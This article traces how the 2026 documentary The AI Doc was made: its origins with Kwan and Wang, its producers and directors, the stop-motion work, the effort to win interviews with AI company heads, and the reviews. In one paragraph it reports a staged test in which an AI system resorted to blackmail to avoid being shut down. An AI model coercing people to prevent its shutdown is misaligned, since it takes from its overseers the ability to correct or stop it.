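# How Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell Made The AI Doc

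## Why Roher took on artificial intelligence after Navalny

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 2026 American documentary about artificial intelligence, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, both from Toronto. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Park City, Utah, on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features released it in US cinemas on 27 March. It runs for 104 minutes. The main character is Roher, who is about to become a father for the first time and is frightened of AI. He questions more than forty people, from campaigners who expect the technology to end in human extinction to enthusiasts who expect it to solve most of the world's problems. They include the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Reviews were mostly good, but the film took only about $1.3 million at the box office.

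Roher was 32 when *The AI Doc* came out, and his reputation rested mainly on *Navalny* (2022), which won the Academy Award for best documentary feature in March 2023. Its subject, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, survived an assassination attempt by poisoning and then investigated it while Roher filmed. The hard part was persuading Navalny, who had dangerous secrets, to give Roher access and the final say over the cut. The story itself needed little help. In On Assignment Podcast's *Navalny*, Roher recalled seeing enormous stakes and, more important for a director, "a beginning, a middle, and a natural end".

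AI had no single protagonist to follow, and nobody knew how the story would end. Roher told the Associated Press, in an interview Newsday carried the week of the release, that the team had started by asking what AI is, why it is good, why it is bad, and what people need to know. He said that answering those questions in ninety minutes was like making a film about "outer space or China or the Bible".

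### The call to Kwan and Wang

The project started with Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Jonathan Wang, who produced it. Their film won seven Oscars at the same ceremony that honoured *Navalny*. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, a question-and-answer piece that the distributor, Focus Features, published to promote the documentary, Kwan says that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch the week after the ceremony and asked what the pair knew about AI. Wang remembers Kwan saying he hoped they weren't being asked to help save the world. The callers told them that the technology was coming fast. Kwan and Wang decided that the public needed a clear and entertaining film to introduce the subject.

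Kwan does not name the callers there, but he comes much closer in *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. "You guys reached out to us," he tells the hosts, the Center's co-founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. He says they did so not too long after ChatGPT appeared, to find out how much he and Wang knew about AI and large language models, the kind of system that ChatGPT runs on. That is nearly the same question as in his other account. Kwan doesn't mention the Oscars in this version, and ChatGPT dates from November 2022, so he could conceivably be describing two separate contacts, but it seems much more likely that Harris and Raskin were the guys from Silicon Valley. Both men also appear in the film, so the first push towards making it probably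 came from two people who already wanted to persuade the public about AI.

Kwan and Wang already knew Harris and Raskin. Wang says in the same episode that during the pandemic he had listened to hundreds of hours of Harris and Raskin talking. He contacted Raskin during the first run of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and the four men met around the time of a San Francisco screening. Wang expected an ordinary Hollywood get-to-know-you meeting, but they discussed what technology was doing to culture, and he now calls that conversation the seed of the film. Even after the later call, according to Kwan, he and Wang did not know whether they would make a documentary or a drama.

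The connection to Roher came from the awards circuit, where Kwan says he and Wang met "the people from *Navalny*", whom they later included in their team. The Associated Press agrees that the groups met there, but reports that they began discussing a collaboration on the circuit, a matter of weeks before the call Kwan describes. Kwan gives no date for Roher's arrival, but Roher contacted Tyrell in the period Kwan calls "after we brought on Daniel".

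### "Absolutely fucking not"

Roher explained on stage at the Sundance premiere how he came to join the film, and Silverstein (2026) reported his account for the festival in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. When the producers asked him directly to join, his first reaction was "absolutely fucking not", because he had just made *Navalny*. They told him the subject was very important and he had to do it. He gave in, but he told the audience that after starting work, "I thought I made a grave mistake." Introducing the film that day, he called it the most personal and the hardest thing he had ever made.

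Roher told the story of his refusal at the premiere, nearly three years after the Oscars, and may have exaggerated his reluctance for the audience. Kwan's account doesn't mention the refusal, but it supports the more important point that the producers had a project and went looking for a director.

By his own account, Roher was asked to make a film about AI, turned it down, and later changed his mind. Press coverage often suggests instead that he picked the subject himself. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, an Associated Press story of 4 March, writes that Roher decided to examine AI as a follow-up to *Navalny*. Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* describes him growing nervous about the technology and so deciding to team up with colleagues who were nervous too. Oprah Winfrey introduced him to her podcast audience as the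 film's creator.

Roher has made no special effort to correct the impression, perhaps because interviewers tend to ask why he wanted to make the film rather than how he came to make it. He has given several reasons, some more relevant than others to his decision to say yes.

### Fear, a child and other reasons

Roher most often says that he made the film out of fear. In *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, an episode of The Oprah Podcast that came out in March 2026, shortly before the film, he said that he had watched AI take over the headlines and that it made him nervous. Once the film was in cinemas, he told the Engadget Podcast, "I wanted to make this movie because I was scared shitless". Much of the rest of that answer was about his confusion. He didn't understand what AI was, why it seemed to have come from nowhere, or why some people spoke of it as the apocalypse while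 others called it the greatest thing ever.

Roher's fear of AI may well explain why the producers could persuade him. ChatGPT had been public for about four months when Kwan and Wang got their call, so he had reason to be nervous before anyone offered him the job. At Sundance, though, he said he accepted because the producers insisted, and fear became "the crux of it" in later interviews. Making the film also changed his fear. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), broadcast on 8 October, he said he was really scared and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

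Roher also connects the film to his wife's pregnancy. He told Winfrey that he and his wife, the actor and filmmaker Caroline Lindy, found out they were expecting a son "at the exact same time" as he was starting to grasp how much AI might change. In a clip from the film that Winfrey played, he gives the pregnancy as his reason for making it: "I started making this movie because my wife is six months pregnant." That line is hard to take literally, because the producers had recruited him and, if the news of the pregnancy did coincide with the start of his worries, the sixth month came some way into the work.

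His remarks to TheWrap at Sundance fit better (the article places the interview at the 2025 festival, evidently a slip for 2026). He says the idea of telling the story through the baby was "an ADHD impulse" that he blurted out on a Zoom call. By then, the people on the call were already discussing how to make the film. Kwan also says the parenthood theme emerged after Roher and Tyrell, who was also expecting a first child, had joined. So the pregnancy seems to explain why Roher came to care about the film as he did more than why he joined. "This is a film about AI, but it's really a film about my family," he said at the premiere. The pregnancy may also have influenced his decision to join, but he hasn't said so in describing how the producers won him over.

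Roher expects filmmaking to shrink, he says in POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, an interview with both directors ahead of the March release. He predicts fewer films and fewer writers, cinematographers and directors, with many people never getting to do the work they dreamed of. He doesn't know how much longer anyone will make films in the traditional way. The following month, in Creative Collaboration's *'The AI Doc' director* (2026), a repost of a Mashable interview, he described creative friends who tried ChatGPT or the video generator Sora and concluded that the skill they had trained for all their lives was now worthless.

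There is little evidence that concern about AI's effect on filmmakers motivated Roher to make the film. He discussed the subject in response to questions. Tyrell presents it as a driving question, and told POV that he and Roher both had it on top of their worries as parents. Roher also uses AI himself. He told Toronto Life, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, that he uses Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to help with research and finds it empowering.

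Roher also says that he stands in for the audience. He told the Associated Press in early 2026 that the film makes him a "proxy for everyone", a "pea-brain regular person" trying to work out what is going on. This describes his role in a film that had already taken shape, so it is unlikely to be why he signed on, but it helps explain why he suited the producers. In the Focus Features interview, Wang praises him as a "BS meter", someone who would interrupt an expert to ask exactly what that meant. The Engadget interview makes clear that Roher really was ignorant of the field, whereas a director who knew it would have had to pretend.

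### What "apocaloptimist" means

Roher also came to the outlook in the film's subtitle while making the film. In the Mashable interview, he says that five years earlier he would have called himself cynical, believing that AI was going to be terrible and nobody could do anything about it. Becoming a father changed that, because he thinks it is irresponsible for a parent to be a cynic or a nihilist. He also gives Toronto Life a family reason. When he broke down in front of his parents during filming, they reminded him that some apocalypse had always been threatening. The Nazis deported his grandfather to Auschwitz when he was fourteen. His grandfather was the only member of his family to survive, and he went on to raise a new family in Canada.

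Roher has defined "apocaloptimism" several times, and his definitions contain both a forecast and an attitude. The forecast is that AI will bring disaster and benefit. "I believe it is both at the same time," he told the Associated Press, and he told Winfrey that the promise and the peril are threaded together. He described the attitude to Toronto Life as a discipline of feeling awe and anxiety at once, and to Engadget as a worldview of refusing to choose between the end of the world and rose-colored glasses. He told Winfrey that it also meant refusing to be cynical and believing in collective action. The forecast and the attitude are connected by his claim that people still have some power to steer along what he calls a narrow path between the good outcome and the bad one.

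Even if the forecast is right, the attitude could be unwarranted, since a technology can hold promise and peril without anyone being able to steer it. In *Movie Review*, the blogger thezvi, who admires the film, reads it as showing how Roher became an apocaloptimist and why he wanted to be one, but not as arguing that apocaloptimism is accurate. He points out that Roher openly asks, midway through, whether there is some way to be an optimist about all this. Roher then searches for relief from panic, whatever the truth turns out to be. Thezvi counts that candour in the film's favour.

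It is less clear who brought the word to the production. Engadget says Roher "arrived at" it, and Liedtke says his quest ended with him embracing the concept, but either could be true even if somebody else suggested it. Kwan tells Focus Features only how the title came together. He says a committee produced *The AI Doc*, a generic title that was accessible for that reason, and the team then added the subtitle to make the film feel special. The "Or How I" pattern recalls *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war, which Liedtke also mentions.

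The word "apocaloptimism" predates the film, although Defacto Film Reviews' *The AI Doc* (2026) describes it as a term coined there. New Philosopher's *Apocaloptimism*, an essay about climate change, was online by April 2025, nine months before the premiere. The essay is probably several years older, since it opens with a NASA scientist's remark about the record warmth of "the decade that just ended". It borrows both the word and its definition from elsewhere. By that definition, an apocaloptimist knows that "it's all going to shit" but expects things to turn out well anyway.

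Unlike Roher, the essay then treats hope as an inadequate response to the climate crisis, along with denial, despair and dread, because hope makes a person's willingness to act depend on believing that things will go well. The essay's apocaloptimist cleans up a polluted canal because it needs cleaning, without first asking whether that will make any difference to the planet, whereas Roher's acts because doing so might make a difference.

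## The producers, the studio and the two directors

*The AI Doc* had five producers. The review site Keith Loves Movies published the credits with the trailer. They list Kwan and Wang under their company, Playgrounds, followed by Shane Boris of Cottage M, Diane Becker of Fishbowl Films, and Ted Tremper, with no company listed. Boris and Becker had both won Oscars for *Navalny*, so Kwan and Wang presumably met them on the awards circuit. Tremper came from comedy. His biography on the film podcast Cinemafile lists the *Borat* sequel and *The Daily Show*, and he had been friends with Kwan for about fifteen years.

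Tremper told the Center for Humane Technology that he first heard about the subject when Kwan phoned him and recommended *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Raskin. Kwan and Wang had already been talking to Harris and Raskin, so at least three of the five producers had learned about AI partly from them.

They still worried about different things. In the Focus Features interview, Wang says he came to AI through the environmental and social problems it was making worse. He was already losing sleep over the planet when he realised how much energy AI would need. Becker fought for women and a wider range of people to be heard on the subject. Boris, whom Wang describes as deeply spiritual, feared that AI would strip humanity of its wisdom, and Kwan kept asking how people could get the future they wanted. Wang mentions no particular worry of Tremper's, whose task was to listen to the other producers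 and both directors and work out how to fit their ideas into one film.

Nobody on Wang's list joined out of enthusiasm for AI, and Kwan is openly hostile to the industry. In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, he says that big tech has broken its social contract with the public and that he expected, as a storyteller, to be in constant competition with its products. He still wanted an even-handed film because, he argues, polarisation leaves the public stuck and lets people with money and influence do what they like. Wang says the producers had to keep reminding themselves to give the other side of whatever they felt most strongly about.

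Their daily duties are harder to separate. Kwan says that some producers arranged cameras, crews and flights, but he doesn't say which ones. He describes himself as mostly a creative producer who made sure that everyone felt heard, while Wang saw his own job as protecting the core of a film that kept changing. Boris brought in Davis Coombe, a friend who had won an Emmy for editing *The Social Dilemma*. That 2020 documentary about social media first drew Kwan to Harris's work. Tremper also led the long effort to get interviews.

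### What Focus Features paid for

Focus Features, a specialty label of Universal Pictures, reportedly bought worldwide rights to the film in October 2024, about a year after production began. The date is poorly documented, and Focus didn't mention the purchase or a price when it announced its release plans in December 2025. If the October date is right, somebody else paid for the first year of work. The film's budget and the names of any other investors aren't public.

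Tyrell's recollections are consistent with Focus joining the film partway through. In StationLM's *Facing the Future Without Looking Away* (2026), a transcript of his April interview with the podcast Past Present Feature, he says when Focus came on, the team didn't know whether the film would play in cinemas, and he wasn't sure Focus knew either. The film eventually opened on more than 750 North American screens. Tyrell had heard the usual stories of studios giving directors too many notes, but he describes Focus's involvement as "a very light touch". A complaint would have been surprising, since he was promoting the film at the time and had never worked with a studio before.

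Focus also stood to earn more from the film than its $1.3 million in ticket sales. According to What's on Netflix's *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc'*, Netflix scheduled the film for September 2026 under an existing deal that typically puts Universal's films on the streaming service Peacock for four months and then on Netflix for ten.

Harris has no financial stake in the film's success, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. This is the reporter's paraphrase, but nothing public contradicts it. In Inskeep (2026), *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*, a National Public Radio interview, the host says Harris influenced the filmmakers but didn't produce the film, and Harris agrees.

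He did have a political stake. Raskin says on the Center's podcast that he and Harris had wanted "a Day After for AI" ever since they gave *The AI Dilemma*. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing President Reagan's thinking. Neither man produced *The AI Doc*, but both had a good deal of influence on it. Lowell A. Meyer, one of the two cinematographers, recalls in No Film School's *Lowell A. Meyer's Visual Rebellion* that the pair sat for interviews during the first weekend of filming. Their worst-case scenarios shook the crew so badly that by the end of the day everyone was talking through the implications with them.

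### Charlie Tyrell

Tyrell had never directed a feature. He was known for *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, an autobiographical short that was shortlisted for the 2019 Academy Awards and, according to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*, won the Canadian Screen Award for best short documentary. His father died in 2008, while Tyrell was at film school, and Tyrell began saving his father's belongings from being thrown out. When his mother found the tapes, he stopped her from discarding them. In the film, he considers whether he can work out who his father was from the things he left behind. Tyrell says he would have shelved the film permanently if anyone in the family had objected.

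Tyrell joined *The AI Doc* around September 2023. By his account, Kwan told Roher that he wanted to make an AI documentary but wasn't a documentary director. Roher replied that he would love a co-director for such a film and that Kwan should meet Tyrell. The meeting took place the next week at the office Kwan shares with his usual directing partner, Daniel Scheinert. Roher's and Tyrell's children were later born a week apart.

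At that meeting, Tyrell says, Wang asked whether the two men would put themselves into the film as expectant fathers, though Roher remembers the idea as his own. Roher more or less agreed on the spot. Tyrell gave what he calls "the coldest no that you could ever give" to someone he had just met. He had already made one film about himself, and he is more reserved than Roher. He also thought two directors with two babies would confuse the audience.

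### How they divided the work

That refusal settled who would appear on screen. Roher did so and questioned the experts, while Tyrell stayed behind the camera, shaped the material and led the animation. TheWrap quotes Roher as saying that Daniel interviewed the subjects, "being himself, which he's best at", and adding, "I can't do that." The words are evidently Tyrell's.

Tyrell says there were no set rules about who did what, and Roher wasn't the only person asking questions. Tremper recalls provoking Harris during filming because it produced sharper answers. Roher joined some interviews by video from another city, and Tyrell watched the interviews with the company heads over Zoom from his room in Toronto.

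Tyrell's most unusual job was directing his co-director. He told Roher which parts of Roher's life would interest a stranger, something Roher often misjudged. In October 2023 Roher recorded a panicked phone call with his parents. Tyrell knew very early that the call would probably have a place in the film, but he said little about it because he didn't want the team to treat the recording as theirs before Roher had had time to think about what had happened.

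At times twelve directors, producers and editors were working at once, according to TheWrap. Roher agreed that this was "a ginormous pain in the ass" but said that no single director could have made the film. The editing set-up made it easy for people to take on parts of each other's jobs, because Coombe and his co-editor, Daysha Broadway, worked in Premiere, a common editing program that Kwan and Tyrell both knew how to use.

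Broadway and Coombe are more specific about the difficulties. In an interview for *Art of the Cut*, a series on editing from the software company Boris FX, Broadway says she cut about 22 versions of the opening. Coombe, who took over later, kept reworking it until all the producers agreed on it. He calls it one of the hardest openings he has had to settle, because the creative team was so big. For Tyrell, the biggest difficulty was distance. The team mostly met on Zoom and made the most progress on the few occasions when everyone was in one room. He says that if he could design the production again, they would all live at a summer camp until the film was done.

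Many of these people already knew one another or joined through friends. Meyer had known Tyrell for years and knew Roher through Roher's wife, Caroline Lindy. Broadway had worked with Lindy on the feature *Your Monster*. Coombe came to the film through Boris, and Tremper through Kwan. These connections probably made it easier for the senior crew to start quickly. Meyer and Roher went to choose a camera only a couple of days before they began filming.

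### A film AI could not have made

Before filming, the team met at Kwan and Scheinert's office and agreed on a guiding idea. Meyer says they wanted to make a movie that AI could not have made, with "human fingerprints, error, and personality all over it". Kwan also wanted to avoid the usual look of technology documentaries, which he says is partly why both directors appealed to him. Roher paints and draws constantly because it helps him cope with ADHD, and he has notebooks from his whole adult life. He painted watercolours of the experts while he interviewed them and gave each of them one. During one interview, he had to stop to explain to a puzzled guest what he was doing.

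Meyer applied the idea to the interviews. He left lighting stands and other equipment in the shot so viewers could see that somebody had set up the interviews. Between interviews he moved a board or changed a guest's distance from the backdrop, so no two set-ups matched exactly. To suggest the extremes in which people discuss AI, he put a bright white light on one side of each guest and a large, light-absorbing black surface on the other. Sharp modern lenses showed the details of faces, and filters softened them a little. The film also mixes in 8mm footage from Roher's family archive and VHS, sometimes for only a few frames.

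Money and space also affected the look. The first interviews took place in a converted living room, about nine feet by thirteen, and Meyer needed a camera that could blur the background enough to make the room seem larger. He chose the Sony FX6 because it was affordable and could record for two hours without constant battery or memory card changes. Meyer says his usual choices, such as the ARRI Alexa, would have been impractical for hundreds of hours of footage even with Focus's backing, but he picked the camera before filming started, probably before Focus had bought anything.

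The editing was less transparent than the visible lighting stands might suggest. Coombe eventually asked for a camera to stay on Roher throughout every interview, because the editors used his reactions so often. He says that many of the reactions in the film are "faked", meaning they come from a different moment in the interview, although the best ones are genuine. The editors also did a fair amount of what they call franken-biting, joining pieces of a person's speech into a statement the person never made in one go. Documentary editors routinely do both, but it matters a little more here because the film depends so heavily on the audience trusting Roher's reactions.

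The team deliberately kept AI out of its creative work, according to *The AI Doc Breakdown*, a No Film School podcast episode with Tyrell and both editors. The episode also mentions transcription tools, which usually rely on machine learning, so the rule probably didn't cover every office task. Tyrell told POV Magazine that he wanted warmth, with fingerprints on the puppets and small mistakes, and that he wanted the film to be the antithesis of AI. But he had built his career on handmade animation, and he told Past Present Feature that the contrast with a shiny digital technology may have contributed to the choice of stop-motion but wasn't the main reason for it. He would very likely have used similar methods for a film on almost any other subject.

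### Less than a second a day

Stop-motion suited the film's argument but was a poor fit for its schedule. Coombe says that a day's work at the animation camera produced less than a second of footage, not counting the time spent building the sets and puppets. Broadway would sometimes send the animation team thirty seconds of her cut with a note on what she had in mind. Filling all thirty seconds with stop-motion would have taken one camera more than a month.

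Some of the designs were especially laborious. One puppet, a magical computer box, had a face made of one-centimetre cubes that stuck to a metal surface with magnets. The animators took off every cube between frames and put it back in a different orientation, and Tyrell accepts the blame for that. His team in Toronto also rebuilt Roher's garden studio at full size, which made it hard to move. For a section about an AI utopia, an animator made digital copies of physical props and moved through them on a computer.

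The crew was filming, editing and animating at the same time, so the animators could finish a scene before anyone knew whether the film needed it. Coombe says they built several beautiful sequences for scenes the editors later dropped, sometimes because an interviewee's metaphor no longer worked and sometimes because the point had drifted too far from the subject. When Coombe joined, the team was still planning a short animated film within the film, about one future in which people get AI right and one in which they don't. Broadway had already edited it from storyboards and recorded temporary voices herself, but the team later abandoned it.

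The editors tried to save what they could from scenes that were cut. The best example is a mountain about five feet tall, made from notebooks, artwork and junk, with a model-railway figure as Roher. The team built it for another scene and called it Bullshit Mountain. When that scene was cut, Coombe suggested using the animation where Roher says he sometimes feels as if he is climbing a mountain. It was renamed Anxiety Mountain and now leads into the interviews with the company heads. Tyrell talks as if the team had designed it for that moment, describing it as a heap of everything Roher had dragged along while making the film, though he thinks it may once have had another name. The editors' version is probably right, because it is more detailed and explains the change of name. The mountain is now in a shed north of Toronto, and Tyrell has offered it to anyone willing to collect it.

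The team had also planned to animate the sequence about the AI race, the film's name for the competition to build and release the technology quickly. Broadway used footage from the video game *Mario Kart* as a placeholder to give the sequence some speed. The finished film uses a montage of television news instead. Coombe says this was partly because jokes no longer suited that point in the story, and partly because the team was "sort of out of the animation budget". Broadway thinks the news footage works better. She says some viewers know AI only as a way to make funny videos, and the montage shows them that people all over the world are already arguing about it.

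## How the interviews were won and why one year became three

When the future partners first discussed making a film together, while on the 2023 awards circuit, they thought they might finish it in a year. The Associated Press story in Newsday calls that timetable "downright absurd", and the film took almost three. The makers have dated only a few steps in between. The other dates here are inferred by comparing their recollections with each other and with a few events outside the production.

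### Eighty emails, six replies

Three weeks after the Oscars on 12 March 2023, Ted Tremper sent more than eighty emails asking leading figures in AI to talk. He got six replies. Roher's Oscar did little for Tremper that spring, though it may have helped later. In its 2026 review of the film, Screen Anarchy credits the award with giving Roher the credibility to reach the best people in the field.

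Newsday reports that those six people, along with time, trust and many off-the-record conversations, eventually led to the company heads. Newsday doesn't name the six. An off-the-record talk carries little risk, since people can be frank about colleagues and employers without having to stand by it in public. Tremper compared the process to the office in *A Beautiful Mind*, the film about the mathematician John Nash, with its paper and red string. Kwan told Focus Features that Tremper had in effect mapped where everyone in the industry stood, and had won people's trust "from the bottom all the way to the top". Presumably a chief executive's staff are less likely to ignore a producer who has already spoken to the company's own researchers than a stranger.

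Over the whole production, the team held about 140 pre-interviews, according to Silverstein, to learn what each person thought and decide whether to film them. A little over forty people ended up on camera. The transcripts came to some 3,300 pages, or about eighty for each person filmed.

Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist and well-known critic of AI hype, is one of the forty and dislikes how the team chose them. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, write that most of the experts seem to come from *Time* magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI. *Time* published that list in September 2023, five months after Tremper's emails, so he can't have started from it. Bender may still be right about the overlap, because someone who works his way up an industry through introductions tends to end up with those whom people in it already consider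 important. She says she agreed to take part because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the talk about AI for his audience, and that he didn't do so.

### The first weekend

Filming probably began in September or October 2023. Tyrell joined around September, and Daysha Broadway had her job interview with him. She says she started cutting as soon as the team had shot its first interview, so that shoot came after Tyrell arrived. It can't have been much later, because Lowell A. Meyer told No Film School that the crew kept filming for two years.

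The timing of the pregnancy also suggests that filming began in September or October 2023. On 16 February 2024, the day news of Alexei Navalny's death broke, Roher said in a radio interview (Connecticut Public, *Director of film 'Navalny' remembers his friend*) that when his wife woke him in the night to tell him, he assumed it was time for a diaper change, because they had "a little baby". If she was six months pregnant in September or October, their son would have been born in December or January. Roher's statement in the film that he started it when his wife was six months pregnant therefore makes sense if he means the start of filming.

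Filming started that autumn, when half of the planned year had already passed. Broadway told *Art of the Cut* that the plan was still to finish in about a year when she interviewed for the job, so the team seems to have reset its one-year schedule.

Harris and Raskin sat for interviews that first weekend, while much of the industry wasn't answering Tremper. They needed no persuading because they had brought the subject to Kwan and Wang. The crew filmed its first interviews in the converted living room at Kwan and Scheinert's office. Meyer says Harris and Raskin were very good at calming people down after frightening them.

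Broadway's early material therefore leaned towards the most worried people. She remembers having a lot of material from Harris and Raskin while working on the opening, including Harris's remark that some people who work on AI don't expect their children to get past high school. She stayed for about nine months, until roughly the summer of 2024.

### A subject that wouldn't keep still

Diane Becker told the Associated Press that the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". The editors dropped one scene for this reason. The crew had filmed Roher in his garden studio trying an AI image generator for the first time. He asked it for a "poop monster", and was surprised, then confused, then terrified by how quickly it produced elaborate pictures of one. The scene was a candidate for the start of the film, but the editors settled the opening last, and by then, Davis Coombe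 says, everybody had done the same thing at home and it just wasn't interesting any more. He says much the same of the explanatory parts, because by the end most of the public more or less understood points that had seemed vital at the beginning.

The team responded by spending less time on what AI could do and more on why companies were releasing it so quickly. Kwan told Focus Features that they decided early to examine the economic, political and ideological drivers, because those would date more slowly than any list of capabilities. In Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, an Inverse article from the month of the release, Tyrell calls this looking for the "evergreen version" of the story, and concedes that a version released a year earlier would have looked very different. The plan was sensible, but it didn't save much time because the film still had to explain the technology to people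 who knew nothing about it.

Coombe joined when the production was, in his words, "kind of in the weeds", and worked on the film for about fifteen months. If he stayed until the premiere in January 2026, he started in September or October 2024, around the time Focus reportedly bought the film. Boris had told him the team had already been working for several years, but it had really been about eighteen months. The two editors' stints seem to have been a few months apart. Paul Rogers, who is credited as an additional editor, may have worked on the film during part of that gap, because Coombe mentions a change to the opening that Rogers had made first.

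### When the chief executives said yes

At that point the team hadn't filmed any of the company heads. Most had first said no, Roher told Toronto Life. He credits Tremper, who "just kept circling back" in a disarming and relentless way.

Another director's experience suggests how hard it was to get an interview with Altman. Liedtke reports that Adam Bhala Lough, whose previous project had earned an Emmy nomination, emailed and phoned Altman for months about a documentary he was making and got no reply. Lough finally commissioned a chatbot that imitated Altman and made it the main character of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*.

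Altman says in *The AI Doc*, "I'm expecting in March," which dates his interview fairly closely. He almost certainly meant March 2025. March 2024 is too early, because Coombe says the team filmed all the chief executives after he joined, and he had not joined by then. Altman announced on 22 February 2025 that his son had been born early, which fits a due date in March. Roher therefore most likely interviewed him between the autumn of 2024 and that February, some eighteen months or more after Tremper's emails.

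It also follows that Roher's son was roughly a year old at the time. Silverstein contrasts Altman's calm about becoming a father with the nerves of two directors who, he writes, "are expecting children of their own". That fairly describes how the film presents them, but Altman was the only man in the conversation still waiting for his first child.

The interviews with Amodei and Hassabis are harder to date. They also came after Coombe's arrival, but the makers haven't said in what order the three men agreed.

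### Musk and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, was nearly the fourth. Silverstein writes that both he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to take part. When Toronto Life's interviewer said the same to Roher, he replied that the team had eventually got Musk to agree, "but he ghosted us at the last minute". Becker and Tremper give the same account as Roher, according to the episode description for *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026), from The Business, a programme about the entertainment industry. Screen Anarchy reports that Musk agreed but never showed up, and Bui writes that he apparently said yes but was "busy".

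These accounts are all compatible if Musk accepted and then either stopped replying or said he was too busy. "Declined" is probably a loose way of saying that he isn't in the film. The more detailed version comes only from people who worked on the film, though, and Musk might tell it differently.

The coverage has less detail about Zuckerberg. Screen Anarchy reports that he never returned the directors' call, which is not quite the same as declining. Liedtke says only that Roher tried to talk to him and failed.

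### The last year of work

Filming continued after the chief executives' interviews. Coombe says the team went back to many of its key interviewees several times, which may help explain the eighty pages of transcript per person.

In the finished film, an interviewee describes an AI system that resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is probably the behaviour that Anthropic reported in May 2025, after a staged test of its model Claude Opus 4. If so, the crew was still recording new material at least a year and a half after the first weekend. Broadway talks as if she had the story while working on the opening, but by the dates above she had left long before then, so she may be remembering the finished film.

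Roher was also making *Tuner*, his first fiction feature, which premiered at the Telluride Film Festival in August 2025, five months before *The AI Doc* reached Sundance. The two productions must have overlapped, and shooting alone normally takes a feature director weeks. But the makers attribute the delay to the changing subject and the late interviews. Those reasons are probably enough to explain it without *Tuner*, particularly since the stop-motion was so slow.

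### Were the questions too soft?

Some critics think the team wasted the access Tremper had won. In his review for The Verge, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) praises the access as excellent but says the film barely tries to use it well. He objects to the "softball questions" Roher asks Altman and Amodei about their feelings on the future. The questions seemed shallow to him given that, by March 2026, Altman was being criticized for a deal to supply AI to the US Department of Defense, and Amodei had spent weeks fighting the Pentagon over what it could do with Anthropic's models.

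Pulliam-Moore accepts that Roher couldn't have seen either dispute coming, and Altman's interview did take place about a year earlier. His stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, is that the film lets both pessimists and enthusiasts make their most extreme predictions with little pushback, so that its first half works like a long advertisement for AI. There was certainly enough to ask Altman about by early 2025, since OpenAI's board had fired him in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Pulliam-Moore doesn't say whether Roher brought that up.

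The directors have since been much blunter about the executives. Roher told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views "insufficient", especially on how companies are releasing the technology. He said Altman scared him the most and called him "extraordinarily good at acting human". He complained that Amodei talks about the AI industry as though it were a high school full of kids he likes and doesn't like. Tyrell told Bui that he believes in the technology but not in the tech companies. He also thought the news about Anthropic had made parts of the film more fitting, whereas Pulliam-Moore thought it had exposed the film's weaknesses. These comments don't really answer the criticism, because criticizing the executives in a magazine afterwards doesn't make up for not asking follow-up questions during the interviews.

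Kwan comes closer to a defence. He told Focus Features that the team wanted everyone from the critics to the chief executives in the film so that viewers could see where they agreed. Hostile interviews would not have suited that aim. They would also have been awkward after the team had spent a year and a half winning people's trust, though the makers don't give that as a reason. The gentler approach did produce some revealing answers. Amodei, who runs one of the companies developing AI, tells Roher that the AI train isn't going to stop, and that anyone who steps in front of it will "get squished".

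Valerie Veatch would not have asked the executives. Her documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which like *The AI Doc* premiered at Sundance in 2026 and features Bender, relies on historians, philosophers and cultural critics. Bui quotes her as saying of the industry's leaders, "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices." She objects that their views already fill the newspapers. That's true of their views in general, but *The AI Doc* is about a race between companies and would be weaker without the people running them.

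### After Sundance

The long production left the film open to criticism that it came too late. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026), written from Sundance, called it "too little, too late" and complained that it couldn't keep up with its subject. The film then played at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in mid-March, shortly before its cinema release. Kwan also describes a showing for high-school students in Salt Lake City, where one heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he used it.

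The film then moved to Peacock and home rental, as advertised on the Center for Humane Technology's website. What's on Netflix gave 15 September 2026 as the date it would reach Netflix in the United States. If Peacock had its usual four months first, the film arrived there around mid-May. There is little confirmation that Netflix kept to its date. In a blog post of 5 October, *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*, Richard (2026) discusses "*The AI Doc* on Netflix" and finds it a little disappointing, but he lives in Sydney and may have been watching the Australian service.

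Three days later, Roher and Harris appeared together on Democracy Now!, which revisited the film after AI-driven hacks and other incidents since its release. Harris argued that the AI race would change once the companies and countries in it were more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other.

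## How the film was built around Roher's own fears

Davis Coombe says in the *Art of the Cut* interview that a film like this has two components, an "academic essay" and a story that keeps the audience watching. The essay had to cover far more than most people would sit through: what AI is, how it works, why it suddenly matters, what is going wrong and what people should do about it. The only story this material offered was the history of the technology, which Coombe thinks most of the public finds dry.

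The baby gave them a better idea. Roher told TheWrap that he came up with it, while Tyrell credits Wang, and each may have suggested it separately. If only one of them did, Tyrell's account is easier to believe, because he credits someone else and has a reason to remember the moment, since that was when he refused to appear on screen himself.

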